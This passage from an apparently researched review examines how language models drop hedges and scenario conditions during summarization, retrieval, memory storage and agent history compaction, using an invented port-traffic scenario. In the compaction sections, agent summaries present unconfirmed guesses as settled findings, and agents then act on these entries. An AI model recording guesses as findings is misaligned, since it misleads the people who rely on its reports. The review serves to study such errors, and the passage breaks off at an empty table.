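Compression explains at most part of why hedges and conditions disappear. "May" and "if the canal closes" are easy to cut because the sentence remains grammatical without them, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer. But when they looked only at rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still made roughly half of their news rewrites sound surer. In Du and colleagues' test, the models preserved certainty better when they summarized for clinicians than when they rewrote for patients, even though only the summary prompt asked for brevity.

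Genre conventions also affect how often models change the certainty of a claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of scientific findings when it paraphrased them and 75% when it wrote them up as news. In one news version, it replaced "provide evidence" with "Scientists have discovered". GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept phrases such as "we find", and its rate rose by only seven percentage points. The rate for journalists was 23.9%, which suggests that the models were doing more than reproducing the average habits of science news. These studies didn't include board briefings, which also favor short, firm statements.

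The third proposed cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer answers that sound confident and widely useful, the model may learn to avoid qualifications. Belem and colleagues cite an earlier study of question answering in which models became biased toward confident wording after this training. Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because it concerns one model and a preview may have had much the same preference training as the others. Neither group ran a direct test, which would give a model the same rewriting task before and after preference training.

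Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they already accept and found almost no relationship (a correlation of about −0.1). This doesn't necessarily conflict with Basmov and colleagues' finding that a model's parametric knowledge affects whether it takes "if" and "might" into account, because the tasks differ. Belem and colleagues measured how strongly a model restated a claim, while Basmov and colleagues measured whether it answered as if the claim were true. A model's knowledge could affect whether it drops a condition without affecting how it handles hedges.

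### Where a lost assumption fits among summary errors

Researchers who classify mistakes in summaries rarely give lost assumptions their own category. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) introduced a widely used scheme that distinguishes errors within a single statement, errors in the links between statements, and content that readers can't verify from the source. According to the survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), the first group includes mistakes about circumstances, such as location, time, manner, direction or modality. Changing "traffic could double" to "traffic doubles" would belong in this group.

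Later versions of the scheme describe circumstances more narrowly. *BUMP* (2022), a collection of summaries with deliberately added errors, lists only time, duration and location. *Where did you get that?* (2025), which adapts FRANK for analysts, gives location and time as its examples. An annotator using either definition might classify a missing "if" as another type of error, or not notice it.

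When the assumption and the claim are in different sentences, the mistake is arguably an error in how statements are linked, a type that automatic checkers are weak at finding. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) tested three checkers on FRANK's 2,250 labeled summaries, and all three generally did worst on these errors.

Two schemes for classifying errors in conversation summaries come closer. *CONFIT* (2021) has separate categories for errors of tense, such as "will go" becoming "went", and of modality, such as a wrong "may" or "could". *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) counts wrong conclusions from unconfirmed events as negation errors. The tense and modality categories still wouldn't cover a summary that copies "Traffic doubles by 2033" from under the heading "Scenario B" but leaves out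 the heading, because no tense or modal verb has changed.

*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* is the exception because its definition of decontextualization explicitly includes presenting hypothetical scenarios as facts. A related category, conflation, covers summaries that merge separate matters, so it would apply to a summary that combines Scenarios A and B.

Linguists applied this scheme to 770 sentences from meeting summaries and found 131 ambiguous ones. About 34% of those, or roughly 45 sentences, had a problem with context. That is about 6% of all the sentences, but this includes decontextualization, conflation and other problems, so hypotheticals presented as facts can account for only part of it.

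The true error rate could also be higher than 6%. The linguists were looking for sentences that one reader could reasonably call faithful and another unfaithful, so their count would leave out a summary that is simply wrong, such as one stating outright that the authority expects the canal to close. The count also starts from the summaries, and many passages in a meeting contain no hypothetical to misreport. To find out how often models lose an assumption, researchers would have to mark every hypothetical statement in the source and check what happened to each one, as Du and colleagues did with diagnoses.

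## What happens when the scenario label is far from the claim

Suppose the port authority's chapter on Scenario B starts on page 90, with a heading and a paragraph explaining that the scenario assumes a canal closes in 2031. On page 115, in a discussion of berths, the planners write "Traffic doubles by 2033" and don't mention the canal. The chapter ends on page 119, and the next chapter, on the budget, uses the authority's real forecast of 2% growth a year.

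At 640 tokens a page, the report is 128,000 tokens long, with about 16,000 between the label and the claim. Software can give a model the whole report at once, split it into chunks and merge their summaries, or retrieve only the passages that seem relevant to a question. Each method can separate the claim from its label in a different way.

No known study measures how often language models present scenarios as forecasts when working with long documents. Researchers have tested whether models keep a condition when shortening a few pages of text, and have counted errors of all kinds in summaries of much longer texts. Both are relevant, but neither shows how often models make this error when the scenario label is 25 pages from the claim.

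### Reading the whole report

If the report fits in the context window, the model can access the scenario label when it processes page 115. It still has to connect the label to the claim on that page and recognize that the new chapter on page 120 ends the scenario.

Models often lose a condition even when it is close to the claim. In *KEEP-Bench*, Man, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress collections of short passages while keeping all the evidence needed to answer a question. In 1,364 of the cases, one required fact held only under a stated condition. For example, one passage said that some invented highlands had 45,000 wildlife species, according to a survey from the previous century. Another paragraph explained that different surveys gave different numbers, so the compressed version had to mention the survey.

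The prompt included an instruction to keep such qualifiers, along with worked examples. Gemma 4 31B kept the condition in 85.2% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 83.5% and GPT-5.4-mini in only 50.1%. The texts averaged about 2,500 tokens, or four pages of the port report.

These models had little room, since their compressed texts were 20 to 27 times shorter than the originals. Across the whole benchmark, raising the sentence limit from half the usual length to twice the usual length increased how often the three strongest models kept all the required evidence by an average of 32.8 percentage points. A missing condition also doesn't always produce a false statement, because the model may have dropped the claim as well. The benchmark's conditions are things like surveys, dates and versions, so the results show how well models keep qualifiers in general, rather than hypothetical assumptions in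 particular.

Man and colleagues also varied distance, using questions with two possible interpretations, each supported by its own evidence. They placed the two sets of evidence side by side, about half the text apart, or at opposite ends, and checked whether the compressed version still distinguished both interpretations. They did not vary the distance between a condition and its claim, which were always in the same passage.

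| Model | Side by side | Half the text apart | Opposite ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.3% | 51.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 47.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.5% | 57.0% | 67.5% |

Distance hurt performance somewhat, though Gemma recovered when the evidence was at the two ends of the text. The models are small, and the texts averaged only 2,800 tokens. The gap in the port report is nearly six times as long as the average text, so the table can't show how much worse a model would do there.

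Position within the document can matter too. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on six collections of documents. For four of the collections, the summaries were generally less faithful to the middle of the input than to its beginning or end. Scenario chapters often come in the middle of a planning report, after the forecast and before the recommendations.

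Each input in the longest collection contained 100 documents and about 88,000 words. GPT-4o's faithfulness score was 84.6 out of 100 when the researchers moved the most important documents to the end, 66.5 when those documents were in the middle, and 62.7 when they were at the beginning. Inputs in the other collections averaged between about 800 and 7,600 words. Models have changed a lot since 2024, so current ones may not have the same weak spots.

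Wan and colleagues scored each summary sentence against every document or section separately and kept the highest score. This is sensible when each sentence draws on one source, but it can miss a scenario label in another section. If a summary of the port report stated "Traffic doubles by 2033", the section containing page 115 would fully support it, so the sentence would get a high score even though the summary had turned a scenario into a forecast.

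### Merging summaries of chunks

When a document is too long for a model's context window, software can summarize it by hierarchical merging. It splits the document into chunks and has the model summarize each one. It then joins neighboring summaries and has the model summarize those, repeating until one summary remains.

With chunks of 8,000 tokens, the port report has 16. The chunks that matter are these:

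- Chunk 8 runs from page 88 to page 100 and includes the Scenario B heading and the canal closure.
- Chunk 9 runs from page 101 to the middle of page 113.
- Chunk 10 runs from there to page 125. It includes "Traffic doubles by 2033", the end of the scenario and the start of the budget chapter.

A model summarizing chunk 10 has no access to the heading or the assumption. The chunk contains two statements about traffic, and only one is a forecast. The model could easily write "The authority expects traffic to grow by 2% a year to 2030 and to double by 2033". A careful model might notice that the figures fit together badly, but chunk 10 alone doesn't explain why.

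If the software merges summaries in pairs, it combines chunk 8 with chunk 7 and chunk 10 with chunk 9. The next two rounds also keep chunks 1 to 8 apart from chunks 9 to 16, so the label and the claim come together only in the fourth and final round, after the model has rewritten each of them several times. By then the summary may mention a canal closure and a doubling of traffic without connecting them.

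Adding chunks one at a time avoids this late merge but involves more rewriting. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), a paper on combining retrieved passages, points out that reducing N chunks to one can put the earliest material through N − 1 rewrites if the chunks are merged one by one, while merging in pairs needs only about log₂ N rounds. For the port report, that is up to 15 rewrites one by one, or 4 in pairs. Fewer rewrites give a model fewer chances to drop a label, but they can't add a label that the chunk never had.

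One remedy is to give the model some of the original text at each merge. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested this with Llama 3.1 on 151 legal cases averaging 156,000 tokens and 194 books averaging 133,000. Their best method picked important sentences from each chunk and gave the model these alongside the summaries as supporting evidence.

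In a manual check of the summaries of one novel, 59.1% of the claims were correct with ordinary merging and 72.7% with the added sentences. These percentages could come from as few as 22 claims per summary, in which case the improvement would be three claims.

When Ou and Lapata replaced the summaries with the extracted sentences, only 48.8% of claims were correct. They suggest that the extracted sentences didn't form a coherent text, which confused the model. The port report shows how this could happen with a scenario. "Traffic doubles by 2033" is an exact quotation from page 115, but it leaves out the assumption about the canal. The method would help only if it also picked that assumption from chunk 8 and kept it through every merge.

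The evidence generally favors reading a document whole if it fits. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's summaries were less faithful when it merged summaries, or updated a running summary, than when it read everything in one pass. Ou and Lapata's results are more mixed. On an automatic measure that compares a summary with its source, ordinary merging with the larger Llama model scored slightly lower than a single pass on legal cases (76.3 against 77.6) and about the same on books. But merging scored higher on a measure that compares a summary's facts with those in an expert's summary (48.2 against 41.5 on legal cases). This may be partly because the single-pass method had to cut off any text that didn't fit in Llama's context window. Merging may therefore cover more of the important content without being more faithful to the source.

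### Retrieving passages

Many assistants answer questions about long documents by retrieval. The software splits the document into passages, often a few paragraphs long, and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives only those passages to the model.

A board member might ask, "How much will traffic grow?" The search would probably return the passage from page 115 and the authority's 2% forecast, because both are about traffic growth. The opening paragraph of the scenario chapter is about a canal, so it may rank too low to be included. The model then has two growth figures and no sign that one of them is hypothetical, so it can't take the condition into account even if it interprets conditionals correctly.

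Garg and colleagues give an example from MemFail, their test of memory systems, which retrieve stored notes in much the same way. A character named Amara writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The system had stored enough to recover this rule, but its search returned notes that described the condition only as "certain visits to places". When asked whether Amara would write from a distant coastal resort, the model answered "Maybe" instead of no.

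The opposite can also happen. Another character, Eldon, performs a private victory jig after a guildmaster gives him a thumbs-up. The search returned a note about the thumbs-up but none about the jig, and the model wrongly answered that a jig was unlikely. In a planning report, this would be like retrieving the canal closure without its consequences, and the board would get an incomplete answer rather than a false forecast.

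### A condition spread across one essay

MemFail also tests what happens when the parts of a rule are in different sentences. In the easier version, the whole rule is in one sentence, as it was for Sylas and his maps. In the harder version, one sentence describes the behavior, another describes the condition, and a third links them, with at least one unrelated sentence between each of these and the next. The essay is 8 to 12 sentences long.

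For example, an essay mentions in one sentence that Gideon paints tiny sailboats inside used teacups. It later adds that childhood keepsakes sometimes turn up and make him nostalgic, and later still that this little ritual usually reappears in those wistful moods. The question is whether he would paint a teacup now that someone has found his old toy soldier, and the expected answer is yes.

Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems with 100 questions of each kind. On the harder version, all four compressed the essays too much, changing their meaning or removing important details. The errors came mostly from summarizing the essays rather than from the later search. In one case, the rule was that a character named Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved notes mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart, but not the threshold.

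Retrieving more notes helped little when the summaries had left out a needed detail, because the other notes didn't contain it either. Using a stronger model inside the memory system didn't reliably help and sometimes made results worse. Systems that stored longer notes generally did better on the harder version.

The researchers also tried storing each essay word for word. This did better on conditional facts than on the benchmark's other tasks, although it rarely beat all four memory systems on any task. But each essay was short enough to store as one entry, so retrieving the behavior also retrieved its condition. A thirty-page chapter would normally have to be split into many entries, so a scenario label on page 90 would again be separated from a claim on page 115.

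The two versions of the test use the same characters and rules, and Garg and colleagues attribute any difference in performance to how the rule is spread out. That can't be the whole explanation, because the wording also changes. The harder essays avoid phrases such as "only if" and "whenever", and instead link the condition to the behavior with words such as "usually" and "most of the time". A model can fairly answer "probably" when asked about something a character usually does, but the answer key still applies the original strict rule.

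In one benchmark example, Marek gives a carved wooden coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. A friend of eight years asks if he will get one, and the model answers, "Probably — but not guaranteed". The benchmark counts this as a reasoning error, but in the retrieved note, Marek is only "usually ready" to offer the coin after seven years. The hedge is consistent with that note, so the error may come from how the system stored the rule.

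### Attaching the label to every passage

A simple remedy is to add a line of context to each passage before storing it. The passage from page 115 might begin "From the chapter on Scenario B, which assumes that a canal closes in 2031". Software can copy the chapter heading, or a model can read the document and write a short description for each passage, a method called contextual retrieval.

*Reconstructing Context* (2025) found that these descriptions improved retrieval, especially when combined with a keyword search that could match words in either the passage or its description. However, the answers a model produced from the retrieved passages were not significantly better. That test used general questions from the MSMarco collection, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions would prevent models from dropping assumptions.

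For the port report, the added line could be useful even if the search already worked well, because the model would receive the claim and its condition together. A line that left out the condition, such as "This passage discusses berth capacity", would help someone find the page but not recognize that its traffic figures are hypothetical.

Another remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, developed a system called Claimify to do this for fact-checking. It processes a text in four steps:

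1. It splits the text into sentences and supplies some of the sentences around each one, with the option of including the headings above it.
2. A model removes anything that nobody could verify, such as opinions.
3. The model resolves ambiguous wording from the context, or sets the sentence aside if the context doesn't settle it.
4. The model breaks what remains into separate claims, adding any implied context in brackets.

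Given the right heading, such a system might rewrite page 115's claim as "Traffic doubles by 2033 (in Scenario B, which assumes that a canal closes in 2031)". Without the heading, it might return the claim unchanged, because nothing in the sentence looks ambiguous.

Metropolitansky and Larson ran Claimify with GPT-4o on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. A model judged that 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the original sentence and its context. Three other methods scored between 89.1% and 99.2%. However, a claim can follow from its source and still lack context that a fact-checker needs.

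To measure whether claims had enough context, the researchers had a model write the fullest possible version of each one, then searched the web for evidence on both the short and full versions and compared the results. By this standard, using Google search, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had enough context, compared with about 78% for the other methods. In most of Claimify's remaining claims, the missing context changed whether the evidence supported the claim. In the rest, the search found support for the short version that didn't support the full one.

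Metropolitansky and Larson describe a weakness that closely resembles the port problem. A list item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a report of what a company has done. The line introducing the list would normally make this clear, but in a long list it may be outside the few sentences the software supplies. A scenario heading 25 pages earlier creates the same difficulty. Including the chapter heading with every sentence would address this with less added text than supplying more neighboring sentences.

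Their test also needs to change before it can cover scenarios, because it requires the short claim to follow from the full one. This works when context only adds detail. For example, if John Smith supported government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, then he supported government regulations. But "traffic doubles by 2033" doesn't follow from "if the canal closes in 2031, traffic doubles by 2033". A test for scenario documents would have to allow for context that shows a claim isn't being asserted, as well as context that narrows it.

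### Why ordinary checks can miss the error

The way researchers score long texts may partly explain why nobody seems to have measured this error directly. Many methods break a summary into small claims and check each one. *DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on this kind of scoring, filters out unverifiable material such as examples and hypotheticals, because counting it could penalize a model unfairly. A filter like this might exclude the faithful claim "In Scenario B, traffic doubles by 2033" but keep the unfaithful claim "Traffic doubles by 2033". The checker could then mark the unfaithful claim as correct because the same words appear on page 115.

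Some other checks are designed to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a judge model that a company was using to check summaries of medical conversations. The judge's prompt told it not to report information missing from a summary. That makes sense for minor details, since every summary leaves something out, but omitting a scenario label changes the meaning of the sentences that remain. Deleting the instruction didn't help the judge catch omissions. It improved only when the prompt explicitly asked it to look for them.

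Another common check is to ask a model questions about a shortened text. Man and colleagues point out that the model can answer correctly from what it learned in training, or through a shortcut, even when the text has lost the evidence. The question might also supply the missing condition, for example by asking what would happen if the canal closed.

The answer keys can be wrong too. ConditionalQA is a set of questions about policy documents, whose answers may depend on conditions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes one question about whether it is acceptable for an employer to announce 25 redundancies without a full consultation. The stored answer is an unconditional "yes", although under the policy employers should always consult. A model that didn't give an unconditional yes would be marked wrong. This single case from an audit doesn't show how common such mistakes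 are.

### When the model writes the long document

Distance from the scenario label may also cause problems when a model writes the scenario itself. Suppose a planner asks for a forty-page report on Scenario B, with an analysis, recommendations and an executive summary. As the model writes, its own sentences make up more and more of the text it is continuing.

The model might open a report by writing that a canal closure "would double traffic". A few pages later, it may write "Traffic doubles and ships queue for days", which is normal in a scenario. As statements without "would" accumulate, the model could become more likely to write others like them. In the recommendations, it might write "The port will need a second terminal by 2033". It could then present this in the executive summary as the port authority's expectation, and many board members read only the summary.

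This mechanism is a hypothesis. None of the studies discussed so far tests whether tense, hedging or scenario labels drift in this way over long outputs.

A small calculation shows why it would matter. Suppose that each new section has a 95% chance of being clearly marked as hypothetical if the previous section was, but only a 10% chance if it wasn't. These numbers are invented. If m is the probability that one section is marked, the probability for the next is

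0.95m + 0.10(1 − m) = 0.10 + 0.85m.

If the opening section is marked, the next section has a 95% chance of being marked, but the tenth section after the opening has only about a 73% chance. If each section had an independent 95% chance, the tenth would also have a 95% chance. The chance declines because the model tends to continue in the style of its previous section, even though an unmarked section follows a marked one only 5% of the time.

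Two results make the mechanism plausible. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o update a running summary one document at a time, it tended either to keep its existing summary or to focus on the newest document. This suggests that a model's earlier output can strongly affect what it writes next, though the task involved no scenarios. Başar and colleagues found that removing the sentence before a modal verb had a fairly limited effect on how predictable the verb's different meanings were to models. If nearby wording also matters more than background in scenarios, a distant label might have little influence on whether a model writes "would" or "will", but the study used small models and short examples.

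There are also reasons to doubt that a model's own earlier sentences lead it to present a scenario as a forecast. The original instruction and the chapter heading usually remain in the context window, so the model can still use them on page 40. A model that plans before it writes, or checks its draft afterward, may avoid or correct the shift. And recommendations often use "will" and "should" by convention, so a change of wording near the end of a report wouldn't by itself show that earlier sentences had influenced the model.

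Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by writing two versions of the same scenario analysis, one that repeats "would" and "if the canal closes" and one that states everything in the plain present tense after the opening. They would then ask a model to add recommendations and an executive summary to each. If the plain version led to more unlabeled claims, the earlier wording would be at least part of the cause. If both led to equally many, the genre of the new sections would be a better explanation, and repeating the label throughout the analysis would do little to prevent unlabeled claims in the summary.

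## What happens when summaries are summarised again

A planner might spend several days working on the port report with an assistant that checks figures, compares scenarios and drafts chapters. The record of this work soon becomes too long for the context window, so the software replaces most of it with a summary. As the work continues, the software has to summarise that summary too. By the third round of summarising, the model may be working without the page that says Scenario B assumes a canal closure.

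### How assistants carry information forward

A language model assistant often works as an agent. It chooses an action, such as a search or a file edit, reads the result and then chooses the next action. An agent that stops partway through a task can leave a handoff note for the next one. Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a model to pick facts out of a conversation and store them as short statements. Compaction replaces a long working history with a shorter summary so that a model can continue the same task.

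Developers tune memory systems for cost, speed and answer retrieval. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, points out that all three goals favor dropping words that don't contain the answer. A system can correctly answer "it doubles" when asked about traffic in Scenario B even if its notes no longer mention the canal, so a test made up of such questions wouldn't penalize the omission.

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems such as Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They sorted the requested content into facts, decisions, plans and the user's goals, and found that 21 prompts ask for decisions or next steps. They didn't record whether any prompt also asks how certain a fact is.

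*ConCise* (2026) gives a formal argument that rewriting a summary can't bring back an assumption it has lost. Let Z be a detail in the original, such as the canal closure, and let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be successive summaries. If the model writes each one from the summary before it, and any new material says nothing about Z, then

I(Z; S₃) ≤ I(Z; S₂) ≤ I(Z; S₁),

where I measures how much a text reveals about Z. The inequality doesn't give the size of the loss, and it no longer applies if the software reopens the report. The paper's remedy is to add new conclusions to the end of the record without rewriting the old ones, although the record then grows with every round.

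Sometimes the software, rather than the model, removes a detail. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one line, about a person's favorite skincare brand, through a running summary. The line was 40% of the way through the text in session 8 and 93% by session 30. When the summary then exceeded its word limit, the software cut the excess from the end, including that line.

### What three rounds of compaction remove

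In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 unusual project rules into a simulated conversation of 88 turns. One rule, for example, set the retry limit at seven attempts instead of the usual three. After one round of compaction, 91% of the rules remained, falling to 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. The model kept working with full confidence and broke the rules it had lost.

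The text also shrank a lot with each round, and by the third it was 31 times shorter than the original. The test therefore can't separate the effects of repeated rewriting and shortening. Both probably contribute, since Belem and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing made X-ray sentences more certain even when they didn't have to be brief. Zahn and Chana also propose a rival way of storing facts, so they have an interest in showing that compaction does badly.

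In another test, Claude summarized 2,000 facts about drugs in a text about 37 times shorter and was then asked about individual facts. It answered 40% of the questions correctly and, for the other 60%, said it didn't have the information rather than making something up. Asking about a missing fact gives the model a chance to notice that it's missing. The model doesn't get that chance when a summary drops a rule, because people don't ask about rules they assume it is following.

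The canal closure is more like one of those rules. If asked whether Scenario B assumes a closure, a model could reply that its notes don't include that information. But if asked how fast traffic will grow, it can answer "traffic doubles by 2033", and nothing suggests that part of the answer is missing.

### When a guess becomes a finding

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested whether an agent could finish a task after compaction, in which a summary replaces the agent's history. They chose 200 tasks in web search, software and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models compress the history to about 10% of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% when Claude Opus 5,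 the best of the twelve, wrote the summaries. Compaction may not explain every failure, because an agent that solves a task three times can still fail on a fourth attempt.

In the failed runs, the researchers looked for "premature commitment", where the summary stated a hypothesis as settled although the history had left it open. They found it in 56.7% of the runs that ended early (coincidentally the same figure as the average above) and 46.0% of those that ran out of permitted actions. They don't report how often it occurred in successful runs, so we can't tell from these figures how much harm it did. Among the failures, agents acted on an unconfirmed guess only about five percentage points more often when the summary contained this error. GPT-5.6-Sol assigned the labels, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

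The error can end a search too early. In one task, an agent had to identify a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. It had just found Emmanuel College, which fit some of the clues, but "Emmanuel" comes from Hebrew. One summary presented the college under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong school two steps later. The agent had also tried "gold rush town" in its own searches, although the question never mentioned gold. All twelve summaries presented the gold rush as one of the question's requirements.

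Another task shows the reverse error, in which a summary treats a settled conclusion as open. The agent had rejected an article because it had eight authors and the question required seven. All twelve summaries kept this mismatch. Three recorded the article as ruled out and one simply listed the mismatch, and all four led to the right answer. The other eight left open whether the article was ruled out. In five of those cases the agent used up its remaining actions, often by investigating the article and its authors again. Over-hedging can waste an agent's actions even when a summary contains every fact. Chen and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate how failures happen, so the cases don't show how common each kind of failure is.

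Min and Chen examined where the entries in 667 summaries came from. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the summaries during tasks in simulated apps, using a prompt from the agent framework OpenClaw. A judge model searched for a source for each of the 26,881 entries in the results the agent had received or in the previous summary. It found none for 17.9% of all entries and 67.7% of the open to-do items. These are upper estimates, because the judge often rejected entries that did have a source.

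In one example, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed the meditation entry to "no". The summary instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. The agent made this mistake in two of three runs.

The researchers traced 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the agent failed by acting on a particular summary entry. Nothing the agent had seen supported 22 of those entries, and earlier results contradicted three more. Many of the runs were variants of the same few tasks, so the researchers' sample is less varied than 35 runs suggests. If each combination of task and failure type is counted only once, acting on a summary entry accounts for 15 of 19 failures.

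Each summary had around four unsupported decisions or to-do items. Only about a fifth of them reappeared in the next summary, but the model kept writing new ones. A planner who checks the first summary of the port report therefore can't assume that the third will be free of them.

Min and Chen's remedy is to delete entries without a source after every compaction. This raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But entries with a source were correct about as often as entries without one (92.2% and 90.6%). Like other checks that look for matching text, the method would also pass "Traffic doubles by 2033".

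### Hedged remarks in memory products

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested memory products with invented conversations about an employee called Alice and which files she was allowed to open. Across twelve such cases, one product, Zep, never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it turned "rumor has it" into one in 11 cases and removed the source from a claim someone else had made in all 12. Zep kept the original wording alongside the new fact, but an agent that retrieved only the fact would not see the hedge.

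Some stored claims had gone out of date. In four conversations, someone mentioned that Alice had become an administrator, and nobody told the software when she later lost that role. Both mem0 and LangMem stored the promotion as an unqualified fact. An agent using those memories wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated their records and the agent made no wrong approvals. Kwon describes the original remarks as hedged, but the quoted examples, such as "Alice made admin last Friday", are casual rather than uncertain, so this result is better evidence that stored facts go out of date than that they lose hedges.

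To test how wording affects decisions, Kwon put a false statement that Alice was an administrator directly into the agent's instructions. When the statement had no qualifier, each of the five models wrongly approved 81% of requests. When it included "probably", Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 approved none, and the other three approved between 24% and 40%. "Reportedly" had little or no effect: four models approved 81% and the fifth approved 68%. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, wrongly approved only 5% across several wordings that presented the claim as hearsay, so newer models may handle such wordings much better.

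Hedges mattered less when the claim was a number. In a budget task, Sonnet wrongly approved 38% of expenses when its notes gave an inflated budget as fact, and 33% when the same amount was preceded by "probably around". Relying on the hedged figure may be reasonable, because it could still be the best one available. The port planners' 70% figure is different, because it applies only if the canal closes.

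Kwon added an instruction to the memory-extraction prompt to keep any hedge or attribution, and wrong approvals based on hedged hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. The model still stored firm statements without adding hedges.

In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) also released a program that compares each stored memory with its source. It flagged five of eight memories that mem0 had written from hedged hearsay, although about one flag in four is a false alarm. In the paper's own collection of memories, 27 of the 29 bad ones contained something the source didn't support, so lost hedges were not the main problem there.

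One of the program's checks looks for dropped if-clauses, so it comes unusually close to testing whether a scenario is still marked as hypothetical. In sentences annotated by other researchers, its word list found 67% of the conditional expressions, and 61% of the expressions it flagged were conditional. The check compares each memory with the best-matching source sentence, so it would probably miss a condition that appears only in a chapter heading.

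### Giving the qualification its own field

Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote all three papers alone, and their main experiments use invented cases. The idea for the August experiment, *Explicit, Not Longer*, came from a fix that failed. In ten trial sessions, Kwon had a model put missing qualifications back into its notes before compressing them. The model changed eight notes, but none of the ten final memories improved. It usually added the qualification in parentheses, and the next compression removed it.

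The experiment tested whether qualifications would survive better in another format. Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects including medicine, news and scheduling, each in two versions with the same qualification. One claim was that a patient is allergic to penicillin. The first version gave the source (the patient's adult son) and the certainty (reported but not confirmed) on separate labeled lines. The second put the same words in parentheses after the claim.

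Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both compressed each of these notes together with seven unrelated ones. The limit for all eight notes was 25 words in half of the trials and 12 in the rest. With three repetitions, this gave 360 trials for each format and model. The same model, in a separate call, then saw only the compressed text and the claim to look for. It answered whether the text stated the claim as established fact, qualified it, or left it out.

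Haiku kept the qualification in 30.3% of trials with labeled fields and 14.4% with parentheses. Sonnet kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%, respectively. Labeled fields did better than parentheses for 37 of the 60 claims with Haiku, worse for 2, and the same for the rest. With Sonnet, they did better for 30 and worse for 8.

A lost qualification can mean either of two things. The claim may survive as a bare fact, which is certainty inflation, or it may vanish altogether, which leaves the summary incomplete but not misleading about that claim. These are Haiku's results at the 25-word limit, rounded to whole percentages:

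| Format | Kept with qualification | Stored as bare fact | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled fields | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Parentheses | 21% | 28% | 52% |

At this limit, fields mainly kept claims from being stated as bare facts, without their qualification. Across both limits, about half of Haiku's improvement came from stating fewer claims as bare facts and half from dropping fewer claims. Sonnet dropped claims about equally often in both formats, so almost all of its improvement came from keeping the qualification attached.

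Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction and a rule for judging it, and repeated the test with Haiku. The qualification survived in 28.6% of trials when it was written as a field and in 13.1% when it was in parentheses, almost the same difference as before. Kwon also labeled 50 of the original results by hand without knowing the format, and agreed with the blind reader on 43. The limits were extremely tight, and Kwon makes no claim about looser limits, where the difference was small.

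Four further formats helped narrow down the cause. Adding labels to separate lines raised retention by 9.7 points for Haiku and 12.8 for Sonnet. Padding the note with an irrelevant sentence helped neither model. Stating the qualification in full sentences ("This came from... It is...") worked about as well as fields, although the test was too small to show that the two are equally good. A system that can't store fields may therefore get much of the benefit from plain sentences.

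Kwon lists nine claims withdrawn from earlier drafts. Three had once been in the title: that labels were not the cause, that the cause was the grammar of the parenthesis, and that fields help most with the weakest models. Two others, that the effect was not reliable and that it depended on the model family, came from a first set of only ten example claims, all about office work. Kwon also withdrew claims that the advantage grows steadily as space shrinks, that bulkier notes get dropped more often, that the blind reader understates the effect, and that an automatic check would keep withdrawn claims out of the paper. The withdrawals make the surviving result more credible, but they also show how easily a small set of examples can mislead.

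Even when a qualification survives, the next model may not respond to it correctly. In Kwon's earlier study, an agent received an outdated budget figure, with or without a note that nobody had checked it against the accounts. Sonnet 4.6 made wrong decisions 67% of the time without the note and 6% with it, while GPT-4o-mini stayed at 66%. In another test, Alice's clearance was correct but carried a similar note, and Haiku 4.5 referred 74% of the requests to someone else when it could have decided them itself.

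That study recommends making the claim itself tentative, while the August paper favors fields or full sentences. The two measured different things. The reader in the August paper had to say whether a qualification was present, whereas the agents in the earlier study had to make a decision and could ignore the qualification. A full sentence such as "Traffic doubles only if the canal closes" might satisfy both recommendations, because the condition is part of the claim, but neither study tested this kind of condition.

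### The canal scenario in three summaries

The summaries below are invented examples, not model output. Kwon's experiments tested how well hedges and hearsay survive one round of compression, so it is unknown how well a scenario field would survive three.

| Round | Prose | Fields |
|---|---|---|
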